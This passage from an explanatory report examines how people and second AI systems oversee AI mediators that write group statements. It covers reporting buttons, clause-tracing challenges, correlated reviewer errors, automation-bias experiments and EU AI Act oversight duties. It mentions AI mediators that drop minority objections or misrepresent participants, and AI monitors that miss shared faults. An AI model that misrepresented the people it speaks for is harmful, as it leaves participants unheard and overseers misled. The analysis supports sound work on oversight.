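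Pressing the report button also removed the person from the experiment. They still received full pay, but someone who was only mildly offended might have preferred to carry on. If only one in ten groups that saw harmful content would have reported it, the upper limit on harmful content would rise from 0.4% to 4%. A better design would let people report a problem and stay, and would ask them to confirm the report, since accidental presses could easily outnumber real ones.

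Above all, a subtle distortion gives people no cause to complain. The researchers routinely left participants' opinions out of statements, and nobody reported it. This isn't surprising, because the button was for reporting offensive content, and a polite statement that ignores someone's view is not offensive. Omissions can therefore be frequent even when nobody complains.

People may not correct an AI even when they easily can. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents join discussions on behalf of absent users. This is closely related to mediation, except that each agent speaks for one person instead of the group. Users can edit their agent's opinions at any time, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action that an LLM rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

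Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. More opinions may well have needed correcting, since in one discussion 36 of the 54 that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. The organisers can't tell whether a user who revised nothing was satisfied or had lost interest, so they shouldn't treat an uncorrected opinion as approved.

### Tracing each clause to its sources

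In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani proposes a way for participants to contest particular parts of a group statement. Software splits the statement into short clauses and scores how close each clause is in meaning to each participant's contribution. It then removes a contribution that is a likely source of a clause, has the AI write the clause again and measures how much it changes. If the clause hardly changes, that contribution probably had little influence.

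Participants could use this to find out why a clause is there or what their contribution influenced. The second search is particularly useful for catching omissions, because it could show Maria that her objection had influenced nothing.

A participant who thinks a clause misrepresents them can challenge it with an explanation of up to 100 words. To prevent flooding, each participant is limited to three challenges per round, though people with less common views get up to two more. The AI offers two or three alternative wordings, and a human facilitator settles any remaining dispute. Facilitators can veto any text if they record their reasons, and participants can force a reconsideration if enough of them (for example, 20%) object. Finally, a random subset of participants reviews the statement, and the whole group votes on the revised version.

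In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but not wheelchair-accessible vehicles, their main point. One of these participants challenges the clause and chooses one of three new wordings, and the software records the change.

Challenges would help this minority much more than the veto, because the 12 would need 28 allies to reach the 20% needed for a veto. The 12 are also too few to win the final vote, so the organisers should publish any dissent with the result. But it is a little worrying that one person can choose new wording for a text that 200 people are meant to accept. The other participants should at least see what has changed before they vote.

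More subtly, the tracing measures influence rather than accuracy. Suppose the neighbours' statement says nobody is concerned about ambulances. If the software removed Maria's opinion, that clause would probably disappear, so the test would correctly identify her as its source even though the clause contradicts her. Scores for similarity in meaning may also miss the contradiction, since they are poor at distinguishing a position from its opposite. Maria would still have to read the clause to catch the error. Detailed tracing could also expose who said what, which Zaghouani acknowledges might discourage people from being candid.

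Nobody has tested the scheme, but Zaghouani outlines an experiment with about 750 people that would cost $11,000 to $15,000. The facilitators' workload is one thing worth testing. He estimates that they would need 30 minutes to review a discussion among 500 people, which is enough time for 15 challenges at two minutes each. Those 500 people could submit more than 1,500 challenges, so the estimate is realistic only if few people submit any or the software resolves nearly all of them.

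### The "democracy-in-the-loop" workshops

Participants could also question and adjust the AI together during the discussion. In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) call this "democracy in the loop", and they add obstacles to make people stop and think. They tried it in four workshops in October and November 2024, with about 30 people in Brussels, 16 in Kraków and 12 each in Madrid and Dublin. Participants discussed how the EU could make AI's effects on jobs fairer. The AI, GPT-4 with access to 30 selected documents, acted as an expert adviser, not a mediator.

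Participants had to agree on a single question for the AI, which a facilitator typed in. The answer appeared on a shared screen for everyone to criticise. Participants could see and choose which documents the AI used. They also took a quiz that sorted them into eight types, such as "technology skeptic", and these types affected how the AI framed its answers.

Participants questioned what the AI's answers left out and how much weight it gave to different sources, and many found the eight types polarising and oversimplified. People in Kraków dismissed government documents, while those in Madrid were wary of news media. In both cities, they wanted answers about local problems that the AI couldn't provide. Having to agree on a question led groups to discuss what they wanted to know before moving on to solutions.

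This suggests that people can criticise an AI's text well when they have time, a shared screen and a skilled facilitator. But the evidence comes from field notes and interviews with the facilitators, there was no comparison group, and nobody counted how many of the AI's errors the participants caught. The designers made the AI's answers flat and bureaucratic to provoke criticism, so a mediator that writes more appealingly might provoke less. Private critiques are still needed, because a lone dissenter may find it hard to speak up in front of the group or to get her question chosen.

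### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

If two supervisors each miss 30% of faults, the share that both miss will be 9% (30% of 30%) only if their errors are independent.

To work out the general case, score each reviewer 1 for a fault they miss and 0 for a fault they catch. If each misses a share m, each score has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both reviewers miss the fault, so its average is the share that both miss. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and here the covariance is r·m(1 − m), where r is the correlation between the reviewers' errors. The share that both miss is therefore

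m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30% of faults (m = 30%) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss 9% of faults. With r = 0.5, both miss 9% + 0.5 × 21%, or 19.5%. The second reviewer then catches only 35% of the faults that the first one missed, instead of 70%. With r = 1, both reviewers miss the same faults, so the second catches none that the first one missed.

Two reviewers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all faults are insults that everyone catches, and half are omissions that each reviewer independently misses 60% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all faults. Both miss 36% of the omissions, which is 18% of all faults, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.43.

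A second reviewer also adds false alarms. The table pairs the earlier supervisor, who has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, with a colleague who has the same rates. As before, 2% of drafts are faulty. Either reviewer can intervene alone, and where their errors are correlated, the correlation applies to both misses and false alarms.

| Reviewers | Faults caught | False alarm rate | Net harm removed | Net harm removed if faults are ten times as harmful |
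|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 5% | 31.5% | 54% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 80.5% | 7.4% | 28.3% | 61% |
| Two, independent | 91% | 9.8% | 25.0% | 68% |

Adding the second reviewer makes things slightly worse when a fault and a needless intervention do equal harm, but it is clearly useful when faults are ten times as harmful. The two reviewers could also discuss each flag before changing anything, which should remove some of the false alarms.

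### Pairs that did no better than individuals

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to follow the automated aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to announce.

Skitka's report to NASA appears to describe the same experiment. It used the flight simulator task described earlier, with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Crew size made no significant difference to either number, nor did telling people they must verify every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen.

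If individuals missed 31% of the unannounced events and two people watched independently, a pair should have missed only about 10%. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size, but perhaps not a small one. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second supervisor with no other task and the power to intervene might do better.

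Later research points to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, using a simulated control room of a chemical plant. People had three tasks, including checking a highly reliable automated process, and worked either as the only responsible operator or with a second one. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. People who shared the checking and expected only a team result checked less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

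The formula would predict this from a modest correlation. If someone working alone catches 70% of faults, a 25% drop means each partner catches 52.5% and misses 47.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 23% of faults, compared with 30% for one person working alone. But a correlation of only 0.3 raises the share that both miss to 30%.

The loafing disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance. They then did about as well as people working alone, and the pair had an advantage. An organisation with two supervisors should therefore score each one separately on planted faults and tell them so in advance. The second supervisor should also judge the draft before learning the first one's verdict. Otherwise they may defer to it, as the consultation researchers seem to have done when they reviewed each other's labels.

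### A second AI as first reader

A second AI is much cheaper than a second person. It can read every opinion and every draft, then list possible faults for the supervisor to check. But the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues showed that AI overseers can raise many false alarms, especially when they read the first AI's account of its own checks.

Labelling each review with the name of the restaurant it described cut the odds of rejecting a sound recommendation by about two thirds. Without labels, about 60% of the wrong rejections came with a stated uncertainty about which restaurant a review referred to, and labelling eliminated these cases. An AI that checks group statements should therefore be shown who wrote each opinion, if only under a pseudonym. It may also do better if it isn't shown the mediator's explanation of why the draft is fair.

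The supervisor can't rely on the AI's confidence to sort good flags from bad ones. The model most prone to false alarms reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. The errors in this experiment were also easy to find, because a review that exposed the error was always on the screen. An objection missing from a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions would be much harder to find.

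Different AI readers can also disagree sharply about whether a text represents people. Low and colleagues had two models compare statements from ten discussions with a baseline, using each user's profile and opinion. One set came from an AI instructed to be specific. GPT-5.4 mini judged these statements more representative than the baseline for 26% of users, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 87%. Both percentages exclude users for whom a model changed its verdict when the two statements were shown in the opposite order. The researchers also found that a GPT model's verdicts varied considerably depending on which model had written the texts. An organisation that used only one of these models would get a clear answer and no sign that another model would have given the opposite one.

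A second AI may also share the mediator's faults. Models that learned from similar text could accept the same false claim, or treat the same slanted wording as balanced or the same unusual argument as unimportant. The risk is greatest when the two are the same model, because the faults left in the mediator's drafts are likely to be ones that model doesn't recognise. Using a model from another developer should help, but how much would need to be tested. One test is to take the faults that participants and blind reviewers find in real drafts and count how many the second AI had also flagged.

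When there are only five opinions, the supervisor can judge the draft alone before looking at the AI's list of concerns. With 1,000, the AI has to review them first, so the supervisor should also check a random sample of the opinions it raised no concerns about.

An AI reader could also raise its doubts directly with the participants. If the neighbours' draft didn't mention ambulances, the AI could privately ask Maria whether she minded the omission. She could answer in seconds, while a supervisor would have to guess.

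## Responsibility, authority and legal duties

A council that uses an AI mediator can answer many complaints by pointing out that a person approved every statement. If that person had little chance of finding the fault in a statement, this answer protects the council and its software supplier but not the participants.

Most research on this problem concerns algorithms that governments use to score or classify individuals, such as defendants and benefit claimants. The European Union's AI Act covers some AI used in dispute resolution, but its oversight duties have not yet taken effect.

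### The case against requiring human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, court rulings and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and many of these documents follow the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Fourteen stress human discretion. In Canada, for example, a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses AI for a decision with serious effects. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

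Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Green cites studies in which American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

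The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it precisely. They suggest that overseers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. But judges already have that authority, explanations often don't help, and automation bias can persist despite both training and instructions to verify.

The second part of the argument is that requiring ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if it can change sentences, the court should have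 asked whether it was good enough to do so.

A council could make the same mistake by keeping an AI mediator that often drops minority objections and telling a supervisor to watch for missing objections. Green would have the council fix the mediator or stop using it.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms seems too broad in the case of mediation. Nobody can check a prediction of reoffending when it is made, but a supervisor can compare a group statement with five members' opinions in a few minutes. Green acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. But the demand for evidence that oversight works applies fully to mediation, because nobody has measured how many faults supervisors catch there.

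Green also notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. This could lead supervisors to reject sound drafts. If 2% of a mediator's drafts are faulty, a perfect supervisor approves 98%. A supervisor who felt obliged to reject 10% to look independent would reject at least 80 sound drafts for every 1,000 reviewed.

### The moral crumple zone

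A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where a person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. That person is usually the one nearest to the accident and may have had little control over the system.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible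 because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

A supervisor of an AI mediator could easily end up in the same position. For example, an employer might assign one supervisor to six live discussions, and in one of them the AI might reveal that a junior colleague will be in hospital. The employer could truthfully say that the supervisor failed to stop the message. But nobody could have followed six discussions properly, and the employer chose that number.

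As a modest precaution, an organisation can record who set the workload, how long supervisors have for each draft and which faults it knew about when it bought the mediator. This record would make it harder to blame the supervisor alone.

### Evidence and public approval before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which a government agency must justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency first rules out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

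If a decision requires a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision requires little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

An agency that plans to rely on human oversight must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests testing it in the laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who will do the job, and monitoring it after adoption.

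The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. Departments must first publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting.

Deciding whether to close a street to cars clearly requires judgement, so under this scheme a council would need evidence that the mediator helps groups like the five neighbours and that its supervisors catch a reasonable share of planted faults. Hardly any organisation could produce both kinds of evidence today.

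Green's scheme covers only high-stakes government decisions, as it would be too much work for five colleagues agreeing on a holiday rota. A more serious problem is that the elected body may want the same outcome as the department it is checking. Councillors who favour closing the street may too readily accept a mediator that produces agreement. Publishing the evidence helps, because opponents of the closure can examine it too.

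Approving a system in advance can't stop it from putting an insult in a later group statement. Green wants governments to stop assuming that human oversight works, but doesn't want to abolish it, so an organisation can sensibly use both advance approval and human oversight.

### What a supervisor can do besides catching errors

A supervisor who catches few errors may still be worth having, because participants can appeal to a named person who can make exceptions and answer for the result. Green himself sets out the case for this kind of discretion, which is that rules can't anticipate every situation and many people think public decisions should respond to individual circumstances. If a participant missed the deadline for objections because her father was in hospital, a supervisor could reopen the discussion, while software with a fixed deadline might not.

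Appeals can also correct errors that the supervisor missed. In a hypothetical group where the supervisor finds only 20% of faults unaided, participants report 40% of the rest, and the supervisor fixes every fault found or reported, 52% of faults are fixed. The share of faults a supervisor finds alone can therefore understate their value.

Green objects that appeals put the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed. Many lack the means to appeal or don't know they can, and a remedy can take a long time. This matters less in mediation if participants see the draft before it takes effect and know whom to contact. But they can't appeal against a fault they don't notice, such as steering.

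Having someone to hold to account is also valuable, provided that person had a fair chance to prevent the harm. A supervisor can explain why they approved a statement and face consequences for not reading it, but it would be unfair to punish them for missing a fault the organisation gave them no time to find.

### A supervisor paid by the body that wants agreement

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell when a supervisor has had a fair chance. They argue that effective oversight requires four things:

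- causal power, which means being able to change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it
- self-control, which means being able to choose an action and carry it through
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests

On their account, someone with the first three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, though not necessarily legally liable. Someone in a moral crumple zone gets the blame without having all three. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, so appointing a supervisor doesn't relieve the council of its responsibility.

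All four conditions are harder to meet if the supervisor works for a body that wants the group to agree. For example, the council might employ the supervisor of the neighbours' discussion and need an agreed plan by Friday to qualify for a grant.

The supervisor's button for rejecting the group statement gives them little causal power if their manager can release the statement anyway. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no real difference "pseudo-options". The supervisor needs the authority to withhold the statement and to report that the neighbours did not agree.

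Epistemic access requires the supervisor to read the neighbours' opinions, know how the AI tends to fail and understand something about the street. The council may hold information that weakens its case, such as complaints about an earlier trial closure, and has little reason to volunteer it. The supervisor should therefore be able to ask for the council's records, and the neighbours should be able to contact the supervisor directly.

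Self-control depends partly on working conditions. A supervisor who receives 40 statements from a council on a Friday afternoon may be unable to stay attentive, however hard they try.

Fitting intentions are probably the hardest condition to secure. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must choose the best candidates and also correct unfairness in an AI's assessments. If the only way to correct it is to interview people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict. The council's supervisor has a similar conflict, because leaving out Maria's objection would help their employer win the grant. Even an honest supervisor might leave it out because they believe that the closure is good for the street and that the objection is a detail.

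Paying the supervisor the same whatever the group decides would remove one incentive, but someone who hopes for promotion will still know what the council wants. It would be better if another organisation employed the supervisor, or if the participants had a say in choosing them. An outsider would cost more and might know less about the street, so the council would have to brief them well.

### What the EU AI Act requires

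The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. If a council buys an AI mediator from a software company, the company is the provider and the council is the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the list of things that the system must enable these people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

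- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

For a high-risk AI mediator, the provider might supply a list of known faults, a way to edit or reject each draft, and a stop button. To reach a "safe state" after a stop, the software should at least tell participants that the AI has stopped and who is taking over. Otherwise, they may keep waiting for a reply or take the AI's last message as final.

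Sterz and colleagues point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. This gap matters a great deal in mediation, where the input is what the participants wrote and supervisors need it to spot omissions. The general requirement that oversight be effective should oblige the provider to show both, but it would be safer for the list to include the input.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor whose manager can overrule every rejection arguably lacks authority. However, Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, so the council could probably comply even if its supervisor had a conflict of interest.

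### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, but providers control only some of its causes. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but it can't stop a council from giving tired, untrained supervisors too many discussions to watch.

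Laux and Ruschemeier therefore suggest reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. If supervisors need the competence and training to oversee the AI, and the law treats automation bias as a threat to oversight, deployers should also have to counter the bias as far as they can. They call this reading plausible, but it is not explicit in the Act.

It is also unclear what "awareness" requires. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't fulfill the duty just by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and so calls for measures that make the bias less likely. The experiments in which general warnings had little effect support their practical point, but a court could still read "aware" more literally.

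They also warn that providers might overcorrect by designing systems that encourage overseers to reject sound output. The provider would look compliant, while the deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences.

A breach can lead to a substantial fine, but enforcement will be difficult because one bad approval is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

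Some cases would be fairly clear. Reading five opinions of average length takes about 80 seconds, so a supervisor who approved 40 statements in ten minutes can't have read all the opinions behind them. The supervisor's record of catching planted faults would be better evidence, and could also clear someone who works quickly but well.

### Which AI mediators count as high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that helps courts interpret or apply the law and AI used similarly in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which settles disputes out of court.

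The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for classifying AI used in alternative dispute resolution (ADR) as high-risk. The outcome must have legal effects for at least one party, and the AI must be intended to help the ADR body with legal work. This work consists of two tasks: researching and interpreting the facts and the law, and applying the law to the facts. One paragraph suggests that the AI must help with both tasks, but another suggests that either is enough. The second reading is more likely because the draft treats the tasks as alternatives for AI used by courts.

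Arbitration will usually meet the first condition, because an arbitrator's award is generally binding. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator analyses the merits of each case, so a similar system would probably count as high-risk if an arbitration body used it in the EU.

Mediation is usually exempt because it ends in a voluntary agreement or in none. But under EU law, the parties can have a court or another authority make their agreement enforceable, which gives it the same effect as a judgment. The draft says legal effects depend on national law and need checking case by case, so a company that sells AI to mediation centres can't assume it is exempt.

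Adding a human supervisor doesn't stop an AI system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that classification. Human involvement can help a provider claim an exemption only by showing that the system's task is minor, for example because the system prepares material for someone else's assessment or improves work that a person has already finished.

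The draft gives the example of an AI that checks a judge's written decision for factual points the judge failed to address. Such a system can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but one that drafts the decision for a judge to review cannot. If the same approach applies to arbitration, a system could be exempt if it checks a human arbitrator's award for omissions, but not if it writes the award for a human to check.

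Most ordinary group decisions fall outside the ADR category. When five neighbours discuss a street or three people divide a donation, no ADR body is involved and nobody is applying the law.

Annex III also covers AI intended to influence elections or referendums, but the draft excludes systems that influence voters only incidentally. If the neighbours' discussion took place before a local referendum, the mediator would fall outside this category as long as its provider did not intend it to influence votes. Even a mediator that unintentionally influenced thousands of voters would not be high-risk under this heading, whereas an AI that analysed a small claim for an arbitrator would probably be high-risk.

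Some mediators may fall under other headings in Annex III. The annex includes AI for recruitment, so a facilitator sold to hiring panels might count as high-risk, particularly if it assessed the candidates. All of this is based on draft guidelines, and the final version could classify these systems differently.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just over a week before that date. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms both dates.

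In December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) yet binds the provider or deployer of an AI mediator. Even after the new start date, systems of a type already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

A weaker duty also covers ordinary mediators. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Union softened this duty in the same regulation, so they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. A council could perhaps comply by giving its supervisors a short course, even if they still couldn't catch a fault afterwards.

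### Rights to human review

Some laws give people a right to human review of a decision instead of requiring a person to supervise the AI throughout. The European Commission notes that under a 2025 amendment to EU rules on consumer alternative dispute resolution (ADR), parties must be told when decision-making is automated and can ask for a human to review the outcome. This right applies whether or not the system is high-risk or uses AI. A customer in dispute with a shop can therefore appeal to a person, but must first notice that something is wrong.

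Green reports that a law Washington State passed in 2020 allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". The law covers only facial recognition, so it would not apply to a city that used an AI mediator to discuss closing a street. None of the policies in Green's survey, including this one, required an agency to test beforehand how well its reviewers and the algorithm worked together.
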